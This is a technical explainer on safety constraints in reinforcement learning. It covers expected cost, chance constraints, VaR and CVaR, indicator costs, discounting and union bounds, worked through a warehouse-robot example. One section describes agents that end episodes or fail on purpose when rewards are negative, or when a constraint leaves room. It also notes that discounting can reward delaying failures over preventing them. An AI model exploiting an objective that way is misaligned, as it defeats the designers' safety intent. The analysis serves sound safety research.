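# Expected indicator costs, violation probabilities and CVaR bounds in safety constraints

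## Expected cost, violation probability and CVaR defined on one example

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Some of the behaviour that earns reward also does damage, as when a robot takes a short cut through a space where people work. Designers therefore often add a safety requirement, usually as a limit on a cost that is separate from the reward. They can limit the cost's average, the probability that it grows too large, or its average over the worst cases, and a system can meet one of these limits while failing another.

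A policy is the system's rule for choosing actions. It gives each available action a probability in each state of the world. An episode is one run under that policy, either to its end or for a fixed number of steps. Each step brings a reward and a safety cost, for example 1 for a step inside a forbidden area and 0 for any other step. The episode cost C is the sum of these safety costs. The policy and its surroundings both involve chance, so C is random, and the same policy can produce a harmless episode and then one with a very high cost. We assume that C is never negative, except where a later section drops this assumption.

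Some papers discount later costs by a factor γ of at most 1, so that a cost incurred t steps into the episode is multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 1, the episode cost is the plain sum of the step costs. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) discounts the cost in one of its two problems. It sets γ = 1 in the other, which limits a probability of failure, because in engineering a future threat often matters as much as a present one.

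The standard mathematical framework is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process describes a task by its states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, and the reward for each step. The constrained version adds one or more cost functions, each with a budget, and the goal is to maximize expected reward while staying within every budget. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) use the framework more broadly in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* and describe seven common ways to formulate its safety constraints.

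### The running example

Suppose a trained policy controls a warehouse robot that usually finishes an episode without incident, sometimes scrapes a shelf and rarely knocks one over. Its episode costs have the following distribution.

| Episode cost C | Probability | Average count in 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 900 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 80 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 20 |

The limit ℓ is the largest acceptable episode cost, here ℓ = 10. A scrape is therefore within the limit, and only episodes that cost 20 are violations. The tolerance ε is the largest violation probability that the requirement allows, here ε = 0.05.

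An expected-cost constraint requires the mean episode cost to stay at or below a budget d, that is, E[C] ≤ d. In the example

E[C] = 0.90·0 + 0.08·2 + 0.02·20 = 0.56.

No single episode has the expected cost of 0.56, and 0.40 of it comes from the 2% of episodes that end badly. The budget d and the limit ℓ are easy to confuse because both are amounts of cost. A policy that costs 20 in half of its episodes and nothing in the rest has a mean cost of 10, so it satisfies a budget of 10 but exceeds a limit of 10 half the time. Notation can also confuse readers, since Wachi and colleagues use the same letter ξ for the budget on an expected cost and the ceiling on a probability.

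A chance constraint requires the violation probability to stay at or below the tolerance, P(C > ℓ) ≤ ε. In the example, P(C > 10) = 0.02, which is within the tolerance of 0.05. Chow and colleagues also count an episode that lands exactly on the limit as a violation, using "≥" in place of ">". At ℓ = 10 the probability is the same under both definitions, since no episode has a cost of exactly 10. At ℓ = 2 it would be 0.02 with ">" and 0.10 with "≥", so the policy would satisfy the constraint only under the first definition.

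The violation can also be an event defined without a cost level. Wachi and colleagues describe the joint chance constraint, which control engineers use to limit the probability that the system enters an unsafe state at any step of the episode. An indicator cost turns such an event into a cost that is 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise.

Their survey also includes a stricter requirement, that the total cost stay within its threshold with probability 1. Any policy that meets this requirement at ℓ = 10 also meets the chance constraint, but the requirement rejects the example policy, which meets the chance constraint comfortably. Such a requirement is a conservative condition, meaning that it guarantees the desired condition but also rejects some policies that satisfy it.

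A chance constraint can also be written as a limit on value at risk (VaR), the smallest cost level that C exceeds with probability at most ε. In the example, C exceeds 0 with probability 0.10, which is more than ε, and it also exceeds every other level below 2 with probability more than ε. It exceeds 2 with probability 0.02, so VaR is 2. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) point out in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* that limits on VaR and chance constraints are equivalent. If C exceeds ℓ with probability at most ε, then VaR ≤ ℓ, because VaR is the smallest such level. Conversely, if VaR ≤ ℓ, then the probability that C exceeds ℓ is no greater than the probability that it exceeds VaR, which is at most ε.

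### CVaR and the split atom

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean cost over the worst fraction ε of episodes. With ε = 0.05 and 1,000 episodes in exactly the proportions of the table, that means the 50 costliest. Twenty of them cost 20. The other thirty have to come from the eighty that cost 2, and since those eighty are all alike it makes no difference which thirty. Hence

CVaR = (0.02·20 + 0.03·2) / 0.05 = 0.46 / 0.05 = 9.2.

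An atom is a single value with positive probability. The atom at 2 has probability 0.08 and straddles the edge of the worst 5%, so the calculation puts 0.03 of it in the tail and leaves 0.05 outside. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) define CVaR using this split in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, and also write it as a weighted average of VaR and the mean cost beyond VaR. The weight on VaR is the share of the tail that the split atom fills, here 0.03/0.05 = 0.6, and 0.6·2 + 0.4·20 is again 9.2. Sarykalin and colleagues split an atom in the same way in an example with six equally likely losses and a tail probability of 5/12. The tail holds two and a half losses, so the two largest count in full and the third largest counts half.

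A common short description of CVaR, the average of the costs beyond VaR, skips the split and gives a wrong number whenever an atom straddles the edge. There are two ways to apply it to the example:

- Averaging all episodes that cost 2 or more gives 0.56/0.10 = 5.6, because that group makes up 10% of episodes and is too large.
- Averaging only the episodes that cost more than 2 gives 20, because that group makes up 2% and is too small.

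The choice of calculation determines whether a limit of 10 is met, since 5.6 and 9.2 are below it and 20 is above it. All three calculations give the same value when the cost has a continuous distribution, which is probably why the short description is still used. Safety costs often count discrete events, so their distributions normally have atoms.

Splitting also keeps CVaR from jumping when the tolerance changes. When ε drops from 0.10 to 0.099, VaR jumps from 0 to 2 and the mean of the costs strictly beyond VaR jumps from 5.6 to 20, but CVaR only moves from 5.60 to about 5.64. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that CVaR is continuous in ε for distributions in general. They also prove that CVaR is never below VaR, and that the two are equal only when no cost can exceed VaR. In the example, that happens once ε drops below 0.02, where both are 20. Their paper also expresses CVaR as the minimum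 of a convex function, and much of CVaR's practical use in optimisation relies on this formula.

One can also fix the mean cost of the worst episodes at ℓ and solve for the fraction of episodes they make up, which is called the buffered probability.

### Which question each number answers

| Quantity | Value in the example | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Mean episode cost | 0.56 | How much does an episode cost on average? |
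| Violation probability at ℓ = 10 | 0.02 | How often does an episode cost too much? |
| VaR at ε = 0.05 | 2 | What level do at most 5% of episodes exceed? |
| CVaR at ε = 0.05 | 9.2 | How bad are the worst 5% of episodes on average? |

If the worst outcome cost 200 instead of 20, with the same probability, the violation probability would still be 0.02 and VaR would still be 2, but the mean would rise to 4.16 and CVaR to 81.2. A designer who limits only the violation probability would not notice the change. A different policy that costs 2 in 28% of episodes and nothing in the others has the same mean as the original policy, 0.56, but never breaks the limit. The mean alone cannot distinguish these two policies, although Markov's inequality uses it to bound the violation probability.

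CVaR is not always the right choice. According to Sarykalin and colleagues, it gives a fuller picture of the danger than VaR when the tail estimates are good. VaR is statistically more stable when they are poor, because it does not depend on the far tail. Rare and severe failures make the tail hard to estimate, so a reported CVaR is only as reliable as the data on the few worst episodes.

### Two ways of indexing CVaR

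Papers differ on whether the level in CVaR is the size of the tail or the size of everything else. Rockafellar and Uryasev, and Sarykalin and colleagues, use the confidence level 1 − ε, so for them 9.2 is the CVaR at 0.95. Acerbi and Tasche, in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (2001), use the size of the tail, the α in "average loss in the worst 100α% cases", so for them 9.2 is the value at level 0.05. They call the quantity expected shortfall and prove that it equals CVaR. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) and *Beyond CVaR* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning, also use the size of the tail. A reader who takes the 0.95 in "CVaR at 0.95" for the size of the tail will compute the mean of the worst 95% of episodes, which is 0.56/0.95, or about 0.59, instead of 9.2.

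Some papers use both conventions. Chow and colleagues divide by 1 − α in their formula, which makes α a confidence level, but then describe the result as the average of the "worst-case α-fraction" of losses. In their CVaR constraint, α is a probability and β a cost, and in their chance constraint the roles are reversed. Sarykalin and colleagues index by confidence level but reproduce an integral formula from Acerbi that is correct only under the tail convention. Evaluated as written at 0.95, that formula averages the lowest-cost 95% of episodes and gives about 0.11 for the running example.

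A quick check on a formula for a tail mean is whether it divides by the size of the tail, whatever letter the paper uses for it. The sign also needs checking, because the worst cases in Acerbi and Tasche, who work with profits, are the lowest values.

### Why an expected cost is the easiest to train on

Most training methods in this field start from the expected-cost constraint because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. E[C] is therefore the sum of the expected costs at each step, just as expected total reward is the sum of the expected rewards at each step. A method that can estimate and improve the reward total can handle the cost total in the same way.

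The two can also be combined into a single signal by subtracting λ times the safety cost from the reward at every step, where λ is a non-negative weight, and training on the difference. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to keep improving the policy while raising λ when the mean cost is above its budget and lowering it when the mean cost is below. The survey also explains why this constraint is convenient in theory. Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in how often the policy visits each state-action pair, so for a small task with known probabilities the problem becomes a linear program, which standard solvers handle efficiently.

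A chance constraint on C is not additive in this way, because a step's contribution depends on what came before it. With ℓ = 10, a step that costs 2 causes a violation if the running total is 9, but not if it is 3. CVaR has a similar difficulty, since a step's cost counts only if the whole episode ends up among the worst. Chow and colleagues handle both by adding the running cost to the state, so that the policy can account for how much of the limit it has already used. This gives the policy a larger state space to learn over. For joint chance constraints, Wachi and colleagues report that most earlier work avoids solving the problem directly and relies on approximations or extra assumptions. One such approximation replaces the probability of ever entering an unsafe state with the expected number of unsafe steps, which adds up over the episode as reward does.

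## Writing a cost whose expected value is the probability of failure

The expected number of unsafe steps only bounds the probability of failure, because an episode with five unsafe steps adds five to the total. A cost that counts each failed episode once gives the probability itself. If A is a failure event and 1_A its indicator cost, then

E[1_A] = 1·P(A) + 0·(1 − P(A)) = P(A).

For the warehouse robot, let A be the event that the episode cost exceeds 10. A occurs in 20 of 1,000 episodes. The indicator cost is 1 in those episodes and 0 in the other 980, so its mean is 0.02, the violation probability. Limiting the expected indicator cost to at most 0.05 is therefore the same as imposing the chance constraint with ε = 0.05.

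Training methods expect costs that arrive step by step, so the designer has to turn the indicator into step costs. Their expected total equals P(A) exactly under three conditions:

1. Every episode in which the event happens contains a single charge of 1, and every other episode contains none.
2. No discount applies, so the charge counts in full however late it falls.
3. The cost adds up over the whole period that the requirement covers.

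Adding the cost more than once per episode makes the expected cost higher than the probability of failure, while a discount or a short horizon makes it lower. Suppose the robot fails with probability 1 in 10,000 at each step and the requirement covers a shift of 1,000 steps, but the test episodes stop after 200. The expected cost in the tests is about 0.020, which is below a tolerance of 0.05, but the probability of a failure during the shift is about 0.095.

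### Ending the episode at failure

The simplest way to prevent a second cost is to end the episode when the failure happens and assign the cost to the last step. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) build a training method on this idea in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*. They call a task "binary" if a run is either safe or not, such as crossing a room with lava in it or walking without ever falling. The state needs no extra information in such tasks, since a run that is still going has not failed yet.

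Stopping early also saves data, because the learner spends no time learning what happens after a failure. But it also means the learner visits fewer states. Sun and colleagues call this limited state visitation and consider it the main difficulty for standard algorithms.

### Adding an absorbing failure state

An absorbing state is one that the system cannot leave. If failure leads to such a state and only the entry has a cost, the total cost is again 1 or 0. An early source for this construction is Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, first published in 2005. Following a 2001 paper by Geibel, they define risk as the probability that a run enters an error state.

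Their example is a chemical plant that may explode if its temperature or pressure rises too far. The reward is the plant's yield, and they think it inappropriate to measure an explosion that affects human lives in the same units. A large negative reward for exploding would normally keep an optimal policy away from the error states, but it would not show the operator how likely an explosion remains, or let the operator set a limit on that probability.

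Geibel and Wysotzki therefore use a second signal for risk. They add an absorbing state η that follows the error states, and assign a cost of 1 to the move from an error state to η and 0 to every other move. A run that fails makes that move once, so the undiscounted total cost is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise, and its expected value is the risk. They put the cost on leaving the error state so that the calculated risk is also correct, at 1, for a run that starts in one.

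They tested the method on a grid of 36 squares, 11 of them error states, where a move went astray with probability 0.21. The policy with the lowest risk kept the risk below a ceiling of 0.13 from all 25 other squares and had an average value of 0.442. A policy trained for reward alone reached 0.46 but exceeded the ceiling from two squares. Their algorithm starts from the lowest-risk policy and raises the weight on reward until the risk from some square exceeds the ceiling. It found a policy between these two that stayed below the ceiling from all 25 squares.

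Many failures are not absorbing, since a robot that enters a forbidden area can usually drive out again. The state can be extended to record whether a failure has occurred. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) does this with a binary variable b. It starts at 1 if the system starts in the safe set, and each step multiplies it by 1 if the new state is safe and by 0 if it is not. Once b is 0 it stays 0, so the probability of a safe episode equals the expected final value of b. The cost can be 1 − b at the end of the episode, or 1 at the step on which b drops to 0 and 0 at every other step. Without discounting, the two total costs are equal for any run that starts safe. With either cost, the robot can keep working after the failure.

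The failure event needs a precise definition when a task also has a goal. Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009), in *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction*, write the probability of reaching a target before an unsafe region as an expected total reward, which stops accumulating when the system reaches either one. One minus that probability is the probability of reaching the unsafe region first only if every run reaches one of the two. A robot may run out of time before reaching either, so the safety requirement must specify whether running out of time counts as a failure.

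### Charging once for an episode cost above ℓ

When the event is C > ℓ, failure depends on the total cost of the episode, not on any single location or action. The natural approach is to add an indicator cost of 1 at the end of the episode if the total exceeds ℓ. In the standard framework, however, a step's cost can depend only on the current state and action. Two episodes of the warehouse robot can end in the same spot with totals of 2 and 20. If the state records only the robot's position, the indicator cost must be the same for both.

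Chow and colleagues solve this by adding the running cost k to the state. After each step, k increases by that step's cost, and the final cost is 1 if k > ℓ and 0 otherwise. The policy must also depend on k, because k determines how much of the limit is left. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) accounts for this by letting the policy depend on parameters of the run so far as well as on the current state.

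For tasks with a fixed budget of allowed cost, Sun and colleagues say that the state should include the number of steps left as well as the budget left. The extra variables make the state space larger. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) track an operating cost in this way in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, which turns a grid of 50 × 50 positions into one of 50 × 50 × 225 cells.

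If step costs are never negative, the running total k stays above ℓ once it exceeds it. The designer can then apply the indicator cost at the step where k first exceeds ℓ and end the episode there. If some steps can reduce the total, the designer has to wait until the episode ends to apply the cost, because a run that is above the limit halfway through may still finish below it.

Sun and colleagues often avoid the running cost by treating any cost as a failure. They report good results on most standard benchmarks, but the condition is conservative. For the warehouse robot, it would also count the scrapes as failures, raising the measured probability of failure from 0.02 to 0.10 and rejecting a policy that meets the original requirement.

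### What a discount does to a single charge

Many implementations discount the safety cost with the same γ as the reward. Let τ be the step on which the failure happens, counting from 0, with τ = ∞ and γ^τ = 0 if it never happens. A cost of 1 at step τ contributes γ^τ, so the expected cost is E[γ^τ]. Geibel and Wysotzki point out that this discounted risk is never larger than the true probability of failure. It can be far smaller if failures come late.

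E[γ^τ] is still an exact probability, but of a different event, namely that the failure happens before a random stop. If the run stops with probability 1 − γ before every step after step 0, whatever the robot does, it reaches step τ with probability γ^τ, and averaging over runs gives E[γ^τ]. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) explains discounting in general as a rough model of a process with such a random lifetime. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) credits the underlying identity to Puterman (1994) and warns that the model may be inaccurate when the real ending depends on states or actions.

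With γ = 0.99, a policy that always fails at step 200 has an expected cost of 0.99^200, or about 0.134, so it satisfies a limit of 0.2 even though every episode ends in failure. The result depends heavily on γ.

| γ | Average steps before the random stop | Expected cost if every episode fails at step 200 | Largest failure probability at step 200 that passes a limit of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.134 | 1 |
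| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.819 | 0.244 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 0.980 | 0.204 |
| 1 | no stop | 1 | 0.2 |

Discounting can also reverse the ranking of two policies. A policy that fails at step 5 in 15% of episodes, and never otherwise, has an expected cost of about 0.143 at γ = 0.99. This is higher than the cost of the policy that fails every time at step 200, so training to reduce the discounted cost can favor delaying failures over preventing them.

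If the requirement covers only the steps up to some step H, dividing the expected discounted cost by γ^H gives an upper bound on the failure probability. Every failure in that period contributes at least γ^H, so P(τ ≤ H) ≤ E[γ^τ]/γ^H. To guarantee a failure probability of at most 0.2 by step 200 with γ = 0.99, the limit on the expected discounted cost has to be 0.2·0.134, or about 0.027. That limit is very conservative for policies whose failures come early.

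It is usually better to choose γ to match the period of use, or to leave the safety cost undiscounted. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a plant with hourly time steps that should last 20 years with probability 0.7. The corresponding γ is about 0.999998.

Geibel and Wysotzki had a practical reason to discount the risk anyway, because their algorithm can oscillate when only the reward is discounted. They suggest learning with the discounted risk while checking the undiscounted risk against the ceiling. On their grid, this gave the same policy as before.

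### The chance constraint behind a discounted cost

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) prove in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* that a limit on the expected discounted cost is equivalent to a chance constraint. Their unsafe region has two states. A failing system enters the first, moves to the second on the next step and stays there. Only the first state has a cost, so each run incurs it at most once.

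For each horizon h, let P_h be the probability that the run is safe from step 0 through step h. Their chance constraint requires

(1 − γ) Σ γ^h P_h ≥ 1 − δ,

where the sum runs over h = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and δ is the tolerance. The weights (1 − γ)γ^h add up to 1, so the left side is an average of the safety probabilities over all horizons. The proof, in the paper's appendix, goes as follows.

1. For a fixed horizon h, the probability of failure 1 − P_h equals the expected undiscounted cost through step h, because the charge can occur only once.
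2. Averaging over horizons with the weights above turns the left side of this equation into one minus the average in the constraint.
3. On the right side, the cost of step t appears in every horizon from t onwards. The total weight of those horizons is (1 − γ)(γ^t + γ^(t+1) + …) = γ^t. The right side is therefore the expected discounted cost.

So the discounted cost is at most δ exactly when the average safety is at least 1 − δ. The weight on horizon h is also the probability that the random stop leaves h as the last step, which connects the proof to the stopping-time interpretation. At γ = 0.99, the policy that always fails at step 200 is safe over horizons 0 to 199, which have a total weight of 0.866, and certain to fail over all longer horizons, which have a total weight of 0.134.

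The main text of the paper makes a small indexing slip by defining safety only through step h − 1, which makes the average failure probability equal to γ times the discounted cost. The appendix defines safety through step h, which makes the two exactly equal. At γ = 0.99 the difference is 1%, which matters much less than the averaging. In a paper with this set-up, "failure probability at most δ" does not mean that the probability of ever failing is at most δ.

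### How ending the episode changes the reward

Ending an episode at failure also cuts off all later reward. This deters failure when the policy's expected remaining reward is positive, but encourages it when that reward is negative. Suppose the warehouse robot gets −1 for every step until it delivers its load, as an incentive to hurry, and has 20 steps to go. Knocking over a shelf would end the episode and raise its remaining reward from −20 to 0.

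Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove a general version for an idealised agent that knows its environment and maximises expected reward. They show that termination is equivalent to entering an absorbing state with zero reward. With non-negative rewards, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate termination, provided some other action has positive value. With negative rewards, it chooses such an action whenever one is available. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] reverses the behaviour, although such a shift normally does not change which policy is best.

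In Geibel and Wysotzki's grid experiment, ending a failed run early deters failure, because the reward is 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise. They call this early end an implicit punishment. In their second experiment, which controls the outflow of a tank, the reward is always zero or negative, and error states have a value of zero. They justify that value by noting that violations after the first do not affect the chance constraint, so the controller could set the ideal outflow from then on and lose nothing more. Only the constraint on risk therefore discourages failure in this experiment.

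Sun and colleagues add a separate termination reward and prove that, if it is low enough, the best policy with early termination is also the best for the constrained task. Their proof assumes an environment without randomness. When chance can cause failures under any policy, a very low termination reward pushes the policy towards the smallest possible failure probability, even if the requirement allows a higher one.

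A chance constraint does not remove the incentive to fail on purpose, because the policy may fail as often as the constraint allows. Schmid and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two actions. One has zero cost and always fails, while the other has a cost of 1 and is safe half the time. If the policy must be safe with probability 25%, the lowest-cost policy picks the zero-cost action in half of its episodes, although always picking the other action would be safe with probability 50%.

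Schmid and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of a delivery robot that had to reach its target safely with probability 0.6 while using little energy. A run that did not arrive in time also counted as unsafe. In the simplest environment, the standard formulation gave unsafe runs an average cost of 0.96 and safe runs 16.38, mostly because many of the unsafe runs stayed near the start. They then changed the objective so that unsafe runs no longer lowered the average cost. The average cost of unsafe runs rose to 6.85, since they were now mostly real attempts that went wrong. The average for safe runs fell slightly, to 16.23.

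If an objective ignored only the cost of unsafe runs, a policy could improve its score by turning a high-cost safe run into an unsafe one. Their objective prevents this by also ignoring safe runs above a certain cost, which do not count towards the required safety probability either.

The rule for ending episodes in training can also differ from the rule for counting failures. *CaT* (2024), a paper on legged robots, argues that cutting off reward at every violation may be too conservative and gives the robot no chance to learn how to recover. It instead makes the probability of a cut-off proportional to the size of the violation, and the robot keeps moving. Cut-offs then no longer correspond one to one with failures, so their frequency is not the failure probability. A separate undiscounted indicator, counted once per episode, still measures that probability, but when failures are rare it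 provides few non-zero values for training.

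## Bounding the probability of failure when unsafe steps are counted

Assigning a cost to every unsafe step gives the learner more non-zero costs than assigning a single cost to each failed episode. The per-step cost also depends only on the current state, so the state does not need to include whether a failure has already occurred. However, the expected total cost only bounds the probability of failure.

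Let an episode have T + 1 steps, numbered 0 to T, and let N be the number of steps on which the system is in an unsafe state. The episode fails if N ≥ 1. Episodes with N = 0 add nothing to the mean, so

E[N] = P(N ≥ 1)·E[N | N ≥ 1].

The last factor is the mean number of unsafe steps per failing episode. It lies between 1 and T + 1, and dividing by it gives

E[N]/(T + 1) ≤ P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N].

The upper bound is exact when every failing episode has one unsafe step, which a single-charge cost guarantees, and the lower bound is exact when every step of every failing episode is unsafe. The upper bound equals the probability of failure multiplied by E[N | N ≥ 1].

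In the warehouse example, suppose that each unit of cost stands for one step inside a forbidden area, so that N is the episode cost C. Then E[N] is 0.56, but only 10% of episodes have any unsafe step. These episodes each cost 2 or more, and their mean cost is 5.6, which is the ratio of E[N] to the probability of failure. With 100 steps per episode, we can conclude from the mean alone only that the probability of failure is between 0.0056 and 0.56.

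The factor also depends on the length of a time step. A robot that spends half a second in a forbidden area is unsafe for 25 steps if it acts 50 times a second, and for 50 steps if it acts 100 times a second. Halving the time step doubles E[N] without changing the probability that the robot fails.

### The union bound

The inequality P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N] is a case of Boole's inequality (the union bound), by which the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. Here the events are "unsafe at step 0", "unsafe at step 1" and so on, and their probabilities sum to E[N]. The sum counts an episode once for each unsafe step, so it exceeds P(N ≥ 1) when episodes can have more than one.

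*Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) used the inequality to plan for spacecraft. Space missions often state safety requirements as probabilities. Before the rovers Spirit and Opportunity entered the Martian atmosphere, ground operators decided whether to correct the course by checking whether the probability of a safe landing was above a threshold, 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity. Dynamic programming computes the best action for every state by working backwards from the last step. It cannot handle such a requirement directly because it needs costs that add up over steps.

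Ono and colleagues therefore replace the requirement P(N ≥ 1) ≤ Δ, where Δ is their tolerance, with E[N] ≤ Δ. They solve the new problem by dynamic programming with a weight λ on unsafe steps. This typically takes 10 to 30 adjustments of λ, even in Mars simulations with four million states per step. The new limit is conservative, so any policy that meets it also meets the original one. Wachi and colleagues give this result as Theorem 2 of their survey and credit it to Ono and colleagues. They state the theorem for a limit on each step's expected cost, but their proof is for a limit on the undiscounted expected count of unsafe steps.

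Ono and colleagues call the expected count the "risk-to-go" and describe it as intuitively the probability of failure, but note in a footnote that it is strictly an upper bound on that probability. Readers who miss the footnote may be confused by a risk-to-go of 3, since a probability cannot exceed 1.

### When the bound is close and when it is not

Papers disagree somewhat about how conservative the replacement is. Ono and colleagues consider the looseness very small in practice, and cite a result that the difference between the two sides is of order Δ² if failures occur independently at each step. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) describes the approximation as conservative, especially over long horizons. Two policies, each run for 100 steps, show how both can be right. One violates safety independently with probability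 0.001 at every step. The other fails in 1% of episodes and stays unsafe for 30 steps each time.

| | Independent violations | Failures that last 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound E[N] | 0.100 | 0.30 |
| True probability of failure | 0.095 | 0.01 |
| Mean unsafe steps per failing episode | 1.05 | 30 |
| Largest probability of failure of this kind under E[N] ≤ 0.01 | 0.00995 | 0.00033 |

The bound is nearly exact when violations are independent, because a second unsafe step in the same episode is rare, but it is 30 times too high when failures last. With lasting failures, a designer who wants at most 1% of episodes to fail and enforces E[N] ≤ 0.01 would allow only one failing episode in 3,000, and would reject the policy in the right-hand column even though it meets the 1% requirement.

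Physical systems usually resemble the right-hand column more than the left, since a robot's position at one step is close to its position at the next. *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) uses a planning method based on Boole's inequality as a baseline for drone and driving problems, and criticizes it as conservative because it neglects correlations in the uncertainty. The baseline also has a separate constraint for each obstacle at each step, so a single step that violates two constraints adds two to the sum.

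A longer horizon loosens the bound on the probability of failure mainly by giving each failure more time to last. If violations are independent and the designer holds the expected number of unsafe steps, E[N], at 0.01, the probability of failure stays close to 0.01 for any number of steps. In the worst common case, the failure is permanent and the designer counts every later step as unsafe. If such a failure is equally likely to begin at any of 100 steps, it adds about 50 unsafe steps on average.

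The limit on E[N] can be safely relaxed only if something outside the policy's control makes failures last many steps, such as a fall from which the robot cannot get up. If every failing episode has at least m unsafe steps, then P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N]/m, so a limit of 0.30 guarantees a failure probability of at most 0.01 when failures last at least 30 steps. But training changes the policy, and the new policy's failures may be shorter. A policy that enters the unsafe region for a single step in 30% of episodes also satisfies E[N] ≤ 0.30.

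The expected number of unsafe steps, E[N], can fall by the same amount whether failures become shorter or rarer. If each failure lasts 30 unsafe steps, cutting that to 15 halves E[N], as does preventing half of the failures. Treating these changes as equal is reasonable if harm grows with exposure, as it does with radiation or overheating, but not if the first unsafe step is a collision.

### Limits on single steps

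Engineers often limit the probability of being unsafe at each step separately, which Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues call a stage-wise chance constraint. This kind of constraint is popular for systems without a fixed end, because the probability of staying safe forever is zero under mild assumptions. For a task of fixed length, they argue that a guarantee of safety over the whole run is generally more meaningful.

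A policy can satisfy a 1% limit on the probability of being unsafe at each step and still fail in every episode. This happens if each episode has 100 steps and the policy is unsafe at exactly one of them, chosen uniformly at random, because the probability of being unsafe at any given step is then 0.01.

If the limits on single steps add up to no more than the tolerance, Boole's inequality guarantees that the whole episode stays within the tolerance. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) points out that the individual limits can differ. With a tolerance of 0.05 and 100 steps, an equal split allows 0.0005 per step. If a robot passes close to people on only 10 of those steps and faces no risk on the others, the designer can allow 0.005 on each of the 10 steps. A limit on E[N] makes this choice unnecessary because it restricts only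 the total, so the training method can allocate risk to the steps where it increases reward the most. Both approaches still overestimate the probability of failure when failures last several steps.

### How much reward the stricter condition can cost

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, estimate how much reward a designer loses by limiting the expected count of unsafe steps instead of the probability of failure. Their constraint requires the average share of safe steps to be at least 1 − δ/(T + 1), where δ is the tolerance, so the average share of unsafe steps is at most δ/(T + 1). Multiplying by the T + 1 steps gives E[N] ≤ δ, and the union bound again limits the probability of failure to δ. For a tolerance of 0.05 and 100 steps, the policy may be unsafe on average at one step in 2,000.

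They also consider a looser limit, which allows an average of at most a fraction δ of steps to be unsafe. Any policy that fails in at most a fraction δ of episodes meets this limit, because at worst every step of a failing episode is unsafe. So every policy that meets the strict limit meets the actual requirement, and every policy that meets the actual requirement meets the looser limit. These two implications correspond to the upper and lower bounds on P(N ≥ 1).

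The best reward under the actual requirement must then lie between the best rewards under the two limits. Let R_strict be the best expected reward under the strict limit, and R_true the best under the actual requirement. Chen and colleagues prove that

R_strict ≤ R_true ≤ R_strict + λ*·δT/(T + 1).

Here λ* is the Lagrange multiplier of the strict limit, the rate at which the best achievable reward rises as the designer begins to loosen that limit. It is large when the limit is hard to satisfy and zero when the limit costs no reward. The upper bound follows in three steps:

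1. Going from the strict limit to the loose one raises the allowed share of unsafe steps from δ/(T + 1) to δ, an increase of δT/(T + 1).
2. Loosening the limit has diminishing returns, so the reward gained is at most the initial rate λ* times this increase.
3. R_true is no higher than the best reward under the loose limit.

Suppose that δ is 0.05, the episode has 100 steps and λ* is 200, so that one more percentage point of unsafe steps would add at most 2 units of reward. The allowed share of unsafe steps is 0.0495 higher under the loose limit than under the strict one, so the strict limit reduces the reward by at most 9.9 units. The actual loss may be much smaller, because the proof compares the strict limit with the loose one rather than with the requirement itself.

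The theorem assumes that the learner can represent every possible policy. For neural networks and similar function approximators, the upper bound holds with an additional error term, which shrinks as the approximator gets larger. At δ = 0 the two problems coincide, since both forbid any unsafe step. How the gap behaves for small positive δ is less clear, because λ* depends on δ and can rise as δ shrinks.

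### Experiments with both kinds of limit

To train on the probability of failure directly, Chen and colleagues estimate how that probability changes with the policy's parameters. The simplest version of their estimate uses only episodes that are safe throughout. An improved version also learns to estimate the probability of staying safe for the rest of the episode, so it can use the steps before a failure and is less noisy.

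In one experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a goal on a 10 × 10 map while avoiding five obstacles, with T = 20. Chen and colleagues trained policies with many weights on safety, some using a reward for each safe step and others using the probability of a safe episode. They ran each policy for 500 episodes. At equal levels of safety, the policies trained on the probability had higher returns overall. The theorem's upper bound on the return held but could be well above the returns these policies achieved.

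The gap between the theoretical bounds narrowed as the required level of safety increased. It did not noticeably narrow in a variant with T = 100, a single obstacle and a much simpler class of policies. The paper attributes this to the multiplier, since the safety limit was harder to satisfy with the simpler policies.

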